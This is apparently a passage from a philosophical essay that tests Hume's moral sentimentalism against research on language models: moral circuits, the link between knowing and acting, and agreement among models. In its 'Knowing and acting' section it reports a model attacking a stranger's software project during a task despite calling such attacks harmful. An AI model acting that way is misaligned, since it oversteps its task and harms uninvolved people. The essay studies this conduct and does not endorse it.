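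The results are mostly encouraging about moral competence, because the models' moral ratings hardly responded to bad grammar, which is irrelevant to right and wrong. They are a problem for anyone who wants one component of a machine to report facts and another to judge them. If a model gives a watch a lower price because a crime took place nearby, its report of the facts is already distorted. Putnam meant something different by entanglement. He thought that nobody can use the word "cruel" properly without evaluating, whereas everyone agrees that the price of a watch does not depend on who is standing next to it.

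In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini looked for the internal components that produce moral verdicts. Given the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". Some components influence that choice, but they might be responding to the moral content, to the judgement of someone's conduct by any norm, moral or not, or just to the word "morally".

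Liga and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities using 227 pairs of short phrases, which five people had checked. The phrases in each pair differed by only a few words, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". Some pairs differed morally, others differed in prudence, manners, artistic quality or the quality of evidence, and others involved no judgement of conduct. They gave the phrases to 14 small and medium-sized open-weight models, with and without the word "morally". They also studied the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair into the other and measured how much this shifted the model's answer.

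Ten heads in each model were already known to influence moral answers. If these heads were specific to morality, they should have accounted for a larger share of the effect in moral pairs than in pairs about manners or prudence. The ratio of the moral share to the other share was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, so the heads were no more important for morals than for other norms. Removing them still reduced the difference in how models treated acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in 400 other scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with only 1 to 3% for removing ten heads at random.

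The models seem to use much the same internal components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a foolish risk. Without the word "morally", the ten heads were just as important for phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person. Other internal features that had seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally". Still, the models could tell which of five standards a phrase concerned, agreeing with the human raters 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In seven of the eight models tested, suppressing the information about which standard applied weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%.

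Liga and colleagues found that adding a single pattern of activity shifted a model's verdicts about both conduct and mere things. This result is unlike Hume's account of people, in which the pleasure we take in a good character differs from the pleasure we take in wine or music. But using the same mechanism for both kinds of verdict does not make a model incompetent. Noticing bad manners does not make a magistrate a worse judge of theft, and psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement.

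Lazar asks whether a morally competent machine without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, and whether finding a state in it that works like an emotion would support the theory. A machine without feelings would not affect the causal version, which is about how people reach their verdicts. It would refute the constitutive version only if its verdicts were its own, and a sentimentalist can say that it took them from people who had feelings when they wrote. Finding a state that works like approval would not help the sentimentalist much, because a model that learns to predict the writing of emotional people might well need to represent their emotions, whether or not it has any.

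### Knowing and acting

Hume's premise that moral judgements influence conduct may not hold for language models. According to Snoswell and colleagues, how well a model understands moral concepts does not predict how well it acts on them. For example, a model might attack a stranger's software project while carrying out a task, even though it says such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

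If moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them, the model's answer is at most a report of what people call harmful, not a moral judgement. If moral judgements can occur without motivation, the model may judge correctly but lack any motivation to act on its judgement, as some researchers say of psychopaths. Frank and Klincewicz pointed out that it is unclear what motivation would be in a machine.

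Hume could give a less dramatic explanation. The model may give more weight to finishing its task than to avoiding harm. Or it may judge the attack only when someone asks about it, as a busy person may act badly without stopping to think. Researchers could test the second explanation by having the model judge the attack immediately before deciding whether to carry it out. If it then attacked less often, its judgements would have some influence on its actions. Calling the attack harmful is also not quite the same as calling it wrong, since a surgeon can call an incision harmful and still make it.

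Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his own research has mostly been about that ability. Nearly all the experiments described here also test the ability rather than the disposition, so a model could pass every one of them and still be dangerous if given unsupervised access to someone's computer.

### Agreement among models

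Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put five classic dilemmas to models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models differed in how readily they chose and in how they weighed rules against outcomes, but their judgements were broadly similar and usually emphasised fairness and reducing harm. This may seem to support the convergence assumption, because the models were trained on more text than any person has read and have no personal stake in the dilemmas.

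But agreement is good evidence only if the judges are independent. If the errors of eight equally reliable judges have a pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging their verdicts is as informative as averaging those of 8 / (1 + 7*r*) independent judges. That is eight judges if *r* is 0, but about 1.1 if *r* is 0.9. Nobody knows the correlation for language models, but Neuman and colleagues expect the models' training texts to overlap substantially. Developers also train models afterwards to be cautious and avoid harm, which would make their answers more alike.

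A model may also give one answer where people give several. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn that models often choose a single meaning for a contested word such as "harmful" or "fair", and that different models may choose the same one. In the ventilator experiment, 61% of the people who had reasoned impartially approved of saving the younger patient. If every model approved, the models would agree on a question that divided people. Saim and Jiang cite research by Russo and colleagues, who found that models draw on a narrower set of moral values than people do and match people's verdicts less closely the more people disagree.

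Agreement between models would mean more if researchers trained them on separate bodies of writing, from societies with different morals, and their verdicts converged as they received more facts. Even that might not support Hume, who thought informed and impartial people would agree because they share a human constitution, which the models presumably lack. It would give more support to Price and Reid, who thought that understanding is enough for moral judgement. But as long as the models learn from human writing, a defender of Hume can reply that they learned their verdicts from people with feelings.
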